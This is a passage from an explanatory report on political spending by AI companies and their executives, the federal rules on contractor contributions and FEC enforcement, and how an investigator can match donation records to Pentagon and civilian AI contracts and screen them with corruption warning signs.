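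The SEC's rule covers gifts to officials. A gift to a super PAC, which spends independently, would not normally count unless the donor was using the group to reach an official indirectly. A rule copied word for word from finance could therefore miss the largest gifts in the AI industry, so its drafters would have to name super PACs explicitly.

If they did, no federal agency could pay the company until 1 September 2027. A company in OpenAI's position could lose up to $198 million, the part of its Pentagon contract ceiling not obligated at signing. But it would lose only a dollar on a $1 sale, and it could keep making agency staff dependent on its product. An AI version of the rule would therefore need to bar new agreements as well as payments.

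The ban would also limit the government's choice of suppliers. The Pentagon's AI office chose four frontier firms in 2025, and if executives at two of them made large gifts, only the other two could compete for contracts. Congress could let agencies waive the ban when they had no good alternative, but the appointees who granted the waivers might be the officials the gift was meant to please. Most executives would presumably stop giving, which is the purpose of the ban, and agencies would then rarely have to exclude anyone.

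Those executives could object that they lose a right because of where they work. In *Blount v. SEC* (1995), the appeals court that later decided *Wagner* upheld the bond-market rule, reasoning that a preventive rule needs no "smoking gun" where the conflict of interest is plain and secrecy is likely. The finance rules also still allow executives to make small gifts and engage in personal advocacy. In its note *Highlights from Wagner* (2015), the law firm Covington expected *Wagner* to hurt a challenge to the SEC's rule by two state Republican parties, and that challenge failed.

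The precedents offer less support for a ban the further the gift is from the contracting decision. A bond dealer who gives to the official choosing among bond dealers has an obvious conflict. An AI executive who gives to a super PAC is several steps away from the contracting officer, and may care mainly about tax laws or state AI laws. A ban limited to direct gifts to candidates would probably survive in court but miss most of the money. Extending it to super PACs would cover that money, but at much greater legal risk.

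### Three gifts from the AI industry

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given millions of dollars to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting President Trump. OpenAI is a government contractor, but the FEC's regulation lets a contractor's officers give from their personal assets at any time, so it does not bar such gifts from Brockman. The gifts would be unlawful if OpenAI had reimbursed him, but there is no public evidence that it did.

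Anthropic's gift is harder to classify. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that the company gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) organisation that advocates AI safety. The exception for executives does not apply because the company itself made the gift. Anthropic had won its Pentagon award the previous July, so the gift probably fell inside the period the rules cover. If that award was an other transaction agreement and Anthropic had no ordinary federal contract, whether it counted as a federal contractor depends on how the statute is read, which is unsettled. A direct order from a civilian agency under its OneGov deal would remove that doubt.

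The main uncertainty is how the money was used. Public First Action is tied to three super PACs, and in the second quarter of 2026 it gave nearly $10 million to one of them, Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backs Democrats. That equals almost half of Anthropic's gift, but the money could have come from other donors. A contractor's gift is unlawful if the contractor asked the group to fund a super PAC, and probably lawful if the terms kept the money out of federal elections. If a contractor gave without instructions to a group that both campaigns and educates, the gift's legality would depend on how broadly the FEC or a court read "any political purpose".

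Even a violation would be weak evidence that Anthropic bought favour from the Pentagon. The money supported candidates who want AI safeguards, and the Defense Secretary labelled the company a supply chain risk in the same year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the group's Public First super PAC, and the law treats that gift the same way as Brockman's.

AMD, a chip company, gave $1 million to the super PAC MAGA Inc. in 2025 and then entered a $1 billion partnership with the Energy Department to build supercomputers for AI. A super PAC is a political committee, so the recipient and use of the money are clear. The Washington Examiner could not establish whether AMD and the department were already negotiating when AMD made the donation.

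If talks were under way at the time of the gift, and the partnership is a federal contract, the gift was probably illegal. If talks began afterwards, the gift was lawful unless AMD held another federal contract at the time. The partnership may not be a federal contract, because private operators run most of the department's national laboratories, and a company that contracts with an operator may have no direct contract with the government. An investigator would want the agreement, the name of the AMD company that signed it, any request for proposals and the first emails between the two sides.

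Under a two-year rule that covered super PACs, AMD's gift would have blocked the payment whether the talks began a month before the gift or a month after, so the date of the first email would matter much less.

### Fines and enforcement

The FEC can impose civil fines, but they have been small. In 2017, Suffolk Construction paid $34,000 for giving $200,000 to Priorities USA Action, a super PAC that supports Democrats, while bidding on and carrying out work for the Army Corps of Engineers. According to the Washington Examiner, press reports described this as the first time the FEC had enforced the ban on contractor contributions over a gift to a super PAC. The Washington Examiner also reported that the Hamilton Company later paid $56,000 over a $300,000 gift in the 2020 election cycle.

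These fines came to 17% and 19% of the gifts. At the same rates, an illegal $1 million gift would bring a fine of less than $200,000. That is trivial compared with a $1 billion partnership, although bad publicity or a criminal inquiry could cost the company far more. Enforcement did increase under the Biden administration.

The Federal Election Commission has been unable to impose fines since 1 May 2025. It has six seats and needs four votes to act, but resignations and President Trump's dismissal of a Democratic commissioner left it with three members that month and two by October. *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary* (Broussard, 2026) reports that staff have continued to review campaign reports, accept complaints and recommend action. However, the commissioners could not resolve cases or issue advisory opinions.

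The ban remained in force throughout. Garrett (2025) explains in *Federal Election Commission* that the loss of a quorum does not affect the Justice Department's power to bring criminal cases. But prosecutors must show that a donor broke the law knowingly and willfully, which is difficult when a company can cite the Chevron decision or doubts about other transaction agreements.

The Senate was due to vote on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on the evening of 7 December 2026. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reports that their confirmation would give the FEC four members. They would face a backlog of more than 300 cases, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for civil penalties. The FEC could pursue the AI gifts of 2025 and 2026 until 2030 or 2031.

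The law firm Perkins Coie notes that a restored commission could also issue the binding advisory opinions AI companies would need to understand how the rules apply to them. But a decision would need the votes of all four commissioners, two Democrats and two Republicans, so any one of them could block it.

Agencies have little power to fill this gap by making bidders disclose their political spending. After the Obama administration drafted an order in 2011 that would have required such disclosure, Congress began adding a rider to annual spending laws that forbids agencies to demand it as a condition of bidding. The rider covers political contributions by a bidder's officers, directors and affiliates, and money the bidder gives to others expecting them to spend it on federal elections. It applies only while the spending law in force includes it. A separate, permanent statute bars the Defense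 Department from requiring this information from its contractors, so a Pentagon contracting officer could not make an AI company list its executives' contributions even if the rider lapsed.

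## Building a record of payments and contracts

Agencies cannot make bidders disclose their political spending, so an investigator has to compile it from other records and match it to each firm's contracts. No official database links the two. Campaign filings identify donors by name, address and employer, but not by the 12-character code that the contract system gives each supplier. The investigator therefore builds one table of payments, one of contract actions, and a third that links every name in the first two to a firm.

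### Payment records and their delays

| Record | What it contains | What it omits | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEC reports | Donors' names, employers, dates and amounts | Gifts to state candidates; the donors behind a nonprofit | Days for large election ads, often months for donors |
| Lobbying reports | Spending per quarter, issues, agencies contacted | The officials contacted; spending on any one contract | 20 days after each quarter |
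| Nonprofit tax returns | Total income and spending; grants to other groups | Donors' names | Roughly 5 to 11 months after the group's financial year ends |
| Inaugural fund report | Donors of $200 or more | How the fund spent the money | 90 days after the inauguration |
| White House ballroom list | Donors' names | Amounts and dates | No deadline |

Super PACs have to report an election ad much sooner than the gift that paid for it. According to PaidForPolitics' *Late money*, a feed of new filings, groups must report spending of $10,000 or more within 48 hours, and spending of $1,000 or more within 24 hours in the last 20 days before an election. They don't have to name their donors until the next periodic report. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million to the super PAC Leading the Future on 12 September 2025, a date listed in Citation Needed's *Leading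 the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The super PAC reported the gifts 20 weeks later, at the end of January 2026. An investigator should therefore record each payment under the date the donor made it, not the date it became public.

FEC data covers only federal candidates and committees. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, also searched state databases and found a $5,300 gift from Brown to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. The sum is small, but Blackburn was a sitting US senator at the time, and FEC data alone would not have shown the gift.

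Nonprofits leave much larger gaps. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* explains that a 501(c)(4) organisation need not disclose even how much it has raised until it files its annual tax return. A nonprofit that received money in February 2026 and whose tax year is the calendar year can delay that return until November 2027, after the two-year term of the Pentagon's 2025 AI agreements has ended. A nonprofit must tell the FEC if it buys federal campaign ads, and if it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC must report the gift. But NOTUS (2026) points out that it can still run ads about a candidate's record on AI if it avoids phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat". Trade associations also conceal their funders. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (2026) gives the example of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include Meta and Microsoft, and concludes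 that nobody knows the full amount of corporate spending on the 2026 elections.

Lobbying reports arrive faster, but firms give only rounded totals. Registered lobbyists and their employers also report their political gifts twice a year, including gifts to inaugural funds and presidential libraries. The investigator can use these reports to check the recipients' lists.

The inaugural fund's report is the more useful of the two records of gifts to the president's projects because it includes amounts. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) notes that President Trump abandoned the tradition of limiting inaugural donations after the 2024 election, and that the AI industry and other interests gave millions. The center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, calls the fundraising an invitation to bribery, but a list of donors alone cannot support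 that conclusion. Meta, Amazon and Google each gave $1 million as companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave $1 million personally, so a search for "OpenAI" among the corporate donors would miss his gift.

In October 2025 the White House released a list of 37 ballroom donors that included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir. The list gave no amounts, and the White House decided whom to include. One amount became public through a court case, when Google's subsidiary YouTube agreed to pay $22 million towards the ballroom to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his account. Whether to record that payment as a political gift or a legal cost is a matter of judgement, and the investigator should flag the entry so that others can remove it.

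### AI groups' totals after the 2026 elections

Two networks dominated AI-related spending on the midterm elections. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, passes money to Think Big, a super PAC that backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has a similar pair, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC.

| Network | Raised by its super PACs | Spent for or against federal candidates | Main donors |
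|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | About $76 million | $37.6 million | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $12.5 million each |
| Public First | About $30 million by 30 September | $26.4 million | Public First Action, the network's 501(c)(4) organisation, about $24 million |

Both "raised" totals are lower than the sums of the committees' receipts, because those sums count money again each time it moves between committees in the same network. Citation Needed gives a total of $80.8 million for Leading the Future's network. That seems to include $5 million that the lead super PAC gave to Think Big, since contributions from the named outside donors add up to only about $76 million. The Public First figures come from another tracker, in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and its companion pages, with about $4.4 million in internal transfers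 subtracted.

Other reported totals for Leading the Future are much higher. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reports that the network announced more than $140 million by April 2026, but that total included affiliated groups, and the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, does not publish its donors. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) and a complaint that Campaign Legal Center (2026) sent to the FEC in May both attribute a total of $125 million to FEC filings. The complaint lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and another $50 million from their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which is probably the same $50 million counted twice.

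The reported spending and remaining funds support the lower figure. Koltai reports that the lead super PAC had paid out about $52 million by the eve of the election, and *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network finished with just over $20 million. Those amounts fit receipts of about $76 million. If the super PAC had raised $125 million, about $50 million would be unaccounted for.

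The main uncertainty about Public First is who funded its nonprofit. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group had raised the $80 million by 30 June, including $20 million from Anthropic. Most of the other $60 million came from donors whom the public cannot identify. Anthropic announced a second $20 million donation in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026).

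*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic stipulated that Public First Action could not use Anthropic's donation on elections. The entry in the payments table should therefore trace the money to the nonprofit but not on to the super PACs, and should note the restriction. The gift could still matter to the elections, because it could pay for staff and research and so free other donors' money for campaign ads.

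Together the two networks spent about $64 million on federal races. Stan puts spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, which leaves about $15 million for other groups, although the two counts end on slightly different dates. These totals exclude some large sums that went elsewhere or were not spent. In mid-2026, an anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, listed two Meta-funded committees that held $45 million and $20 million and had not begun to spend.

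The biggest gift by an AI executive in these filings may not appear in any count of AI groups. Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump (Singh, 2026, *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile*). MAGA Inc. went on to spend $471 million and finished the elections with almost nothing left, according to Political Wire's *Trump’s Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026). This gift matters more to a study of procurement than most gifts to AI groups because the president has power over the agencies.

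Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million from AI developers and leading individuals to industry super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. If that total includes the $125 million figure from the May complaint, it may be about $50 million too high.

### Payments to shell companies

Super PACs must name the people and companies they pay. Campaign Legal Center's complaint alleges that Think Big and American Mission avoided this by routing nearly all their spending through two companies, which passed the money on.

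By the end of April 2026, Think Big had reported spending $6.7 million, 96.8% of it with Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had reported spending $4.4 million, 94.4% of it with Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both vendors registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, used mail centres in Nevada as their addresses and had no website. Summit Ridge's only other known political client was a Florida committee that Leading the Future also funded. Yet American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for television and digital ads, text messages, consulting, website services and banking fees.

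American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) of 10 June lists four payments to Summit Ridge, totalling $550,701.24, to support candidates in Oklahoma and Alabama. It gives the date, candidate and exact amount for each payment. However, an investigator cannot tell from descriptions such as "media placement / text messages" which broadcaster, consultant or phone company did the work.

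A super PAC does not normally have to list its suppliers' own suppliers. The center argues that these two companies are extensions of the super PACs rather than independent businesses, so the super PACs must report who ultimately received the money. The facts make this plausible, but a new firm with one main client can also do real work, and the FEC has not ruled on the complaint. By late October, more than $30 million had been paid through new Delaware companies, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

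Leading the Future reports its donors, but the arrangement could conceal payments to a consultant who works for the super PAC and also advises an official, or to a company owned by an official's relative. Such a payment would be a more direct way to influence a purchasing decision than an ad in a House race. In the payments table, the investigator should enter the shell company as the recipient and mark the final recipient as unknown.

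### What contract databases contain

USAspending.gov, the government's public spending site, takes its contract data from the Federal Procurement Data System, where agency staff record each award and modification. Each record lists the supplier and its parent company, the buying office, the dates, the amount obligated, the potential value, and how many firms bid. Negative obligations are common because an agency can withdraw money it committed earlier. An investigator who adds up only the positive amounts will overstate what a firm received.

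Neither system includes classified contracts, and the Defense Department's records become public only after 90 days. A firm that sells mainly to intelligence agencies can therefore appear to sell almost nothing. USAspending has also been unreliable for finding other transaction agreements. The procurement data system holds many of them in a separate category, so the investigator needs to search that category as well.

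Many agencies buy software from resellers such as Carahsoft, which hold contracts covering hundreds of products. The database then lists the reseller as the supplier, and the AI firm appears only in the description, if at all. Searching descriptions for "ChatGPT", "Claude" or "Gemini" will find some of these orders, but it may also return contracts that mention a product but include little of it. The reseller keeps part of the price, so the value of even a correctly matched order overstates the AI firm's income.

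Subcontracts are even harder to trace. The main contractor must report its direct subcontracts above a modest threshold, but not the layers below them. It can also leave out general supply arrangements that serve many customers, and a defense contractor's company-wide licence for an AI model may be one of those. The investigator can sometimes learn from a press release that a model runs inside another firm's system, but not what either firm earns from it. In that case, the record should include the relationship and leave the amount blank.

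A record based on dollars also works poorly for discount deals. Agencies do not have to report most purchases below a minimum size, so a $1 order for ChatGPT may leave no entry. Even if the order is recorded, the number of agencies and users is a better measure of the deal's size than its price. It also helps to record when the deal ends and the price after that.

### Ceilings and obligations at the Pentagon

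A full entry needs the ceiling, the obligation and the outlay, which is the money the government has actually paid. Counting ceilings as revenue can overstate what a company has received. The Pentagon's four mid-2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had ceilings totaling $800 million, but the department had obligated only 1% of OpenAI's $200 million ceiling at signing, and an obligation is not yet a payment.

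A contract's ceiling can also stay the same after the government stops doing business with the vendor. The Defense Secretary banned Anthropic's services in March 2026 in a dispute over terms of use, but the announced ceiling of $200 million did not change. A federal judge later overturned the ban.

OpenAI's agreement is easy to count twice. The contract record dates it to June 2025, but the Pentagon's AI office included OpenAI in its joint announcement in July. These are probably the same agreement, which could be checked using the agreement's number.

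The announcements said little about what the Pentagon was buying. With help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, The Intercept sued for the papers under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, covering the four agreements and later amendments. OpenAI's was the only agreement included for putting a firm's models on classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent papers from the other firms.

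Under all four agreements, the firms brief the Pentagon on their models and comment on its AI strategy, and the Pentagon may give them test data, briefings on military operations, and its plans for adopting AI. This exchange has no price in a contract database, but a firm that knows the department's plans, and has helped to shape them, may have an advantage over outsiders in the next competition. Later versions of the agreements added products and services, but the government redacted their descriptions, so an investigator can see that the purchase grew but not what was added.

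A record needs to distinguish drafts from signed agreements. The Intercept, for example, asked only for final documents and received a version of OpenAI's agreement numbered P00003, which described models for national security uses that would have "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they would seldom decline a request. Nothing in the release was labelled a draft, but a separate document showed that OpenAI and the government had both signed an expanded version of P00003 on 6 February 2026.

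OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the signed agreement did not contain it. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow at an unspecified date. A Pentagon spokesperson said that no active contract with OpenAI contained the phrase.

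The signed page proves that the parties agreed to some version of P00003, but not that they agreed to this text. OpenAI's account is consistent with the Pentagon's later statements, but both had reasons to disown the phrase and neither produced the final document. The 27 February version has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all of its text. An investigator can record that the Pentagon sought these terms, but should list the final terms as unknown.

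Less is public about the next round. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the Defense Secretary on 6 July that the department had given no details of the agreements beyond permission for "lawful operational use". She asked for the full terms, whether they were the same for every company, how officials had chosen the eight, and which other companies had negotiated without success.

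Those answers would fill several empty columns in a contracts table. The names of the unsuccessful companies are especially important, because without them an investigator can study only the winners. Warren also asked why the department chose Reflection, which had not publicly released a model, and whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives. Her question doesn't show that such contacts took place, but it is a reason to look for them.

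### Matching names to firms

Deciding whether two records concern the same company takes care. Leading the Future's filings list a $100,000 gift from "Perplex Ai Inc.", which is evidently the AI company Perplexity. Anthropic employees give their employer as either "Anthropic" or "Anthropic PBC". A list of aliases solves most of these cases, provided the investigator keeps the original spelling next to the corrected one so that others can check the match.

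Corporate ownership changes, so the table that links names to firms also needs dates. xAI held its own Pentagon agreement in 2025 and is now part of SpaceX. If the investigator assigned all of xAI's past records to SpaceX, a 2025 gift from a SpaceX executive would appear next to an AI agreement that SpaceX did not hold at the time. But Elon Musk controlled both companies, so an analysis based on who controls a firm might still combine their records. The investigator can group records by the legal owner at the time in one analysis and by the controlling person in another, and should say which grouping each analysis uses.

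Researchers usually link an individual's gift to a company through the employer that the donor reports. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes software that collects new FEC filings every six hours, groups variations of a company's name, and replaces reports that a committee has amended. Matching by employer still depends on what donors report. Anna Brockman's employer field, reproduced in Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026), contains only a note that the committee had requested the information, so a search by employer would find her husband's $12.5 million but miss hers.

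### Whose gift counts as the firm's

Once the names match, the investigator still has to decide whose money to count as the company's. Depending on that decision, OpenAI's contributions to Leading the Future range from nothing to $75 million.

| Whose gifts count as OpenAI's | Total to Leading the Future |
|---|---|
| The company's own | $0 |
| Also its president's | $12.5 million |
| Also his wife's | $25 million |
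| Also those of its investors Andreessen and Horowitz | $75 million |

Counting only donations from the company itself is the narrowest measure and the easiest to defend, but it misses the main route by which AI money enters federal elections. Adding senior executives' donations is reasonable for most questions about procurement, since officials are likely to know about them. When a spouse gives the same amount on the same day, the couple probably decided together, so it makes sense to count the Brockmans' donations together and also report them separately.

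Gifts from investors can be counted more than once. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $50 million and hold stakes in many companies that could benefit from it. If the investigator counted the full amount for each company, the total would far exceed what they gave. Former insiders pose a similar problem. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) includes "leaders" of Palantir among the network's funders. This seems to refer to $250,000 from a company linked to Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir but left its management years ago.

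Ordinary employees may oppose their employer's interests. Transformer's *Public First* (2026) lists a $5,000 gift from an OpenAI employee to the super PAC that competes with the one OpenAI's president funds. Six Anthropic employees, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $3.15 million to the Public First super PAC, in line with the company's own giving, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. All six gifts came within seven weeks in May and June 2026, which suggests that colleagues may have encouraged one another but does not show that the company directed them.

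The widest counts can mislead badly. One report credited Anthropic's "backers" with $174 million in gifts to Democrats. That is more than four times what the company has pledged to Public First Action, and about 55 times what its employees gave to the Public First super PAC. "Backers" can include investors whom Anthropic does not control and who may have supported Democrats long before they bought shares. The figure also leaves out gifts to Republicans, such as the $250,000 that co-founder Tom Brown gave to a super PAC for Senate Republicans, as Shultz reports. It is a poor measure of what Anthropic spent, though it might help explain how an official treated the company if that official believed the money was Anthropic's.

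Best practice is to keep a separate column for each kind of donor and choose the main measure before looking at the contracts. Otherwise an investigator can keep widening what counts as a firm's money until a pattern appears.

### One firm in one quarter

A common unit for joining the two tables is the firm-quarter, which combines one firm's payments and contract actions over three months. Federal agencies start their fiscal year in October, so using calendar quarters and converting the contract data is safer. OpenAI's entry for July to September 2025 might look like this.

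| Field | Entry | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | 12 September: Greg Brockman to Leading the Future, $12.5 million | Executive's gift, not the company's |
| Payment | 12 September: Anna Brockman to Leading the Future, $12.5 million | Employer field blank; matched through her husband |
| Payment | Greg Brockman to MAGA Inc., $25 million | Made between 1 July and 22 December; needs the exact date from the FEC filing |
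| Defense agreement | Defense Department with OpenAI Public Sector LLC | Signed in June; July announcement probably repeats it |
| Ceiling | $200 million over two years | An upper limit, not revenue |
| Obligation | $1,999,998 at signing, in the previous quarter | New obligations this quarter unknown, so blank rather than zero |
| Civilian sales | ChatGPT offered to every agency for $1, from August | Number of users more informative than price |

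The Pentagon signed its agreement about three months before the Brockmans' gifts to Leading the Future, so those gifts could have influenced the award only if someone had promised them in advance. They could have influenced later changes, such as the February 2026 amendments, which belong in that quarter's entry. An article that Campaign Legal Center cites reported that the White House was annoyed by Leading the Future, which planned to support candidates from both parties, so a gift to it was unlikely to please the administration. The $25 million to MAGA Inc. could plausibly have done so, and the investigator most needs to find the date of that payment.

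## Screening contracts for warning signs

Once payments and contracts are in one record, an investigator still has to decide which contracts to study, since few could request and read the full file on each of the 1,743 AI contracts that Denford, Dawson and Desouza counted. A screen is a rule that selects contracts for closer study based on features already in the database. These features are warning signs, such as a single bidder, that are more common where favoritism occurs but do not prove it. The Open Contracting Partnership (2024), which promotes open procurement data, calls them red flags. Integrity Watch, whose website *Red Flags* screens EU contract notices, cautions users that a flagged notice does not necessarily imply corruption.

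Researchers also average the signs over many contracts to compare towns, agencies or periods. In *Computational Approaches to the Study of Corruption*, Villamil, Kertész and Wachs (2023) consider the signs useful for such comparisons, though they accept that no number of signs can prove that one award was corrupt.

### The seven signs in the Favoritism Risk Index

The Favoritism Risk Index combines seven warning signs in US federal contracts into one score. Fazekas and colleagues built it to compare political donors with other firms. They started with about 2.1 million contracts from 2004 to 2015 and kept those above $180,000, which left just under half a million contracts. They then recorded which signs each contract showed.

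| Sign | When a contract has it | How it could help a favored firm |
|---|---|---|
| Single bidder | Only one firm made an offer | Officials may have written terms that kept rivals away |
| No public notice | The agency did not advertise the purchase on the government's contracting site | Rivals may not hear of it |
| Noncompetitive procedure | The agency did not hold a fully open competition | Officials can choose the firm directly |
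| Non-open solicitation | Officials negotiated with one supplier or asked selected firms for quotes | Officials can more easily set generous terms |
| Later modification | The agency added work or agreed to other changes within the contract's scope | The price, quality or deadline can shift in the firm's favor |
| Tax-haven registration | The supplier's corporate group is registered in a tax haven | The firm can more easily hide money it passes to a politician |
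| Debarment | The supplier or a linked company appeared on a federal debarment list | The firm may have a history of fraud or bribery |

The simplest score would count the signs. But an official who skips competition has no need to rig the scoring as well, so a contract with more signs is not always more suspicious. The researchers instead used factor analysis, which looks for a hidden quantity that would explain why some signs tend to occur together. In its basic form, the model gives each contract a hidden level of risk, F, and a tendency, T, towards each sign k:

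T_k = λ_k F + e_k

A sign appears when its underlying tendency, T_k, passes a cutoff. The loading, λ_k, measures how closely that tendency follows the hidden risk, F, and e_k covers everything else that affects it. If only F connects the signs, the correlation between two tendencies equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. The researchers estimated the correlations from how often each pair of signs occurred together, then found the loadings that best reproduced them. A contract's score is the sum of its signs, weighted according to their loadings.

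Four signs carry almost all the weight in the index: no public notice, a noncompetitive procedure, a non-open solicitation and a single bidder. The other three (modifications, tax havens and debarment) have very small negative weights, so a debarred supplier slightly lowers a contract's score. Fazekas and colleagues regard these three as complementary ways to favor a firm, and say the four main signs come from the stages of a purchase that political appointees control most. In effect, the index measures how closed a purchase was up to the award, so it is of little use for testing a claim that a payment improved a firm's terms after the award.

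The four main signs can also occur together for an innocent reason. When an agency lawfully buys from the only capable supplier, the database records that one decision as a noncompetitive procedure, a solicitation to one source, a single offer and, often, no public notice. Factor analysis cannot establish whether the hidden quantity behind the signs is favoritism or just the decision to buy without competition, which agencies make for about a third of their contract spending.

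### Checks against evidence of corruption

Fazekas and colleagues compared the index with three surveys of perceived corruption in US states, two of reporters and one of the public. The correlations were in the expected direction but only between 0.2 and 0.3, so the index and each survey share about 4% to 9% of their variation. The comparison is loose because at least one of the surveys asked about state governments, while the index covers federal purchases that suppliers carried out in each state. The researchers also combined the signs in three other ways and got very similar scores, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.98. This suggests that the exact weights matter little, but all four versions could share the same flaw.

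Known scandals test the warning signs more directly. In 2018 the EU's anti-fraud office reported serious irregularities in 35 Hungarian street-lighting contracts. The winner, Elios, had belonged to the prime minister's son-in-law at the time. Wachs, Yasseri and colleagues (2018), in *Social capital predicts corruption risk in towns*, compared the towns that had hired Elios with other Hungarian towns. The Elios towns awarded 64% of their contracts to a single bidder or without an open call, against 58% elsewhere. On an index that averages eight signs, they scored 0.30 against 0.28. These differences were probably not due to chance, but they are too small to identify the towns involved. The lighting contracts were only some of each town's purchases, which would have diluted any effect. One steered AI contract would be just as hard to detect from a federal agency's average.

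*'Red flags of corruption' in World Bank projects* (Kenny and Musatova, 2010) looked for 13 common warning signs in a small sample of water and sanitation contracts. Almost every contract had at least one, and possibly tainted contracts did not have notably more than the others. Concentration of work among a few suppliers seemed a better guide. That measure would not help much with frontier AI, where a few firms would dominate even if every official were honest.

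Decarolis and Giorgiantonio (2022), in *Corruption red flags in public procurement*, ran a larger test using Italian police records. They studied 12,786 roadwork contracts and classed a winning firm as risky if police had ever investigated an owner or top manager for corruption-related crimes. Risky firms won 15% of the contracts, and firms involved in cases that ended in a conviction won 2%.

Simple statistical models using signs that the anticorruption authority already collects did poorly. About 23% of the contracts they flagged had gone to risky firms, and they found only 31% of all such contracts. The paper's error counts imply that risky firms won about a quarter of the contracts in this test, not 15%. If so, picking contracts at random would have worked about as well. A random forest, which averages many decision trees and can use combinations of signs, did much better. About 88% of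 the contracts it flagged had gone to risky firms, and it found 45% of all such contracts. But random forests tend to fit the data they learn from very closely, as the paper acknowledges, so the method would probably do worse on new contracts.

### Why AI contracts set off the signs

*Uncovering High-Level Corruption* (Fazekas and Kocsis, 2017), an earlier attempt to measure corruption from contract data, treats a single bid in a competitive market as suspicious. A single bid is odd for office chairs, which many firms sell, but less surprising for running a frontier model on a classified network. Still, by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight technology companies for classified networks, so an office that receives only one bid for an ordinary writing assistant should be able to explain why.

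Secrecy has a similar effect. Fewer firms can bid when a contract requires security clearances, and an agency may be unable to publish a notice that describes a classified need.

Fazekas and colleagues built their index on contracts under the ordinary federal rules, so it does not cover other transaction agreements, such as OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement with the Pentagon. The $180,000 minimum also excludes the $1 deals for ChatGPT. An investigator could look for the same warning signs in these agreements but would have to interpret them carefully. For example, a follow-on purchase after an open prototype contest would look closed even though rivals had a chance to compete earlier.

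AI firms also replace their models every few months, and each replacement may require a contract change. In late 2025, the think tank StateWatch helped add a warning sign to Ukraine's procurement system that flags any contract with three or more amendments. Judging by the numbering of its documents, OpenAI's Pentagon agreement had reached its third modification within eight months, so this rule would have flagged it. New model versions could fully explain the modifications, but the government redacted the descriptions of what it added.

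### Comparison groups and signs for AI

An investigator can account for many of these ordinary causes by comparing AI contracts with cloud or cybersecurity contracts from the same office and years, since those also need specialised suppliers, security approvals and frequent updates. Suppose an office receives only one bid on each of 60% of its AI contracts, compared with 25% of all its contracts. If the figure for cybersecurity contracts is 55%, most of the gap probably comes from buying specialised technology.

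Comparing firms can also make a pattern more suspicious. Hvylya's *Last-minute feeding frenzy* describes a Financial Times analysis of nearly 350,000 Hungarian contracts. Firms linked to Viktor Orbán, the prime minister at the time, won 69% of their contracts in 2024–25 without a rival bid, up from 45% between 2010 and 2023. The average for all Hungarian companies stayed at about 29%, so a general shortage of bidders cannot explain the rise. The linked firms could still have moved into industries with few bidders, so the comparison group should consist of firms that sell similar products.

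A comparison group can also hide favoritism. If an appointee steers both cloud and AI contracts to donors, the two will look alike. Adding cloud contracts from an agency with different leadership would help. Small numbers are also a problem, because in an office with five AI contracts, one award moves the rate by 20 percentage points.

Some useful signs are specific to AI and require reading the documents.

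| Possible sign | What to check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only one model meets the requirements | Which models were on sale when the agency issued them | The work needs an unusual feature |
| Only one firm holds the required security approval | Whether the work involves classified data | The agency expects to add such data later |
| The agency's test suits one model | Whether staff chose the test after seeing vendors' results | It is the standard test for the task |
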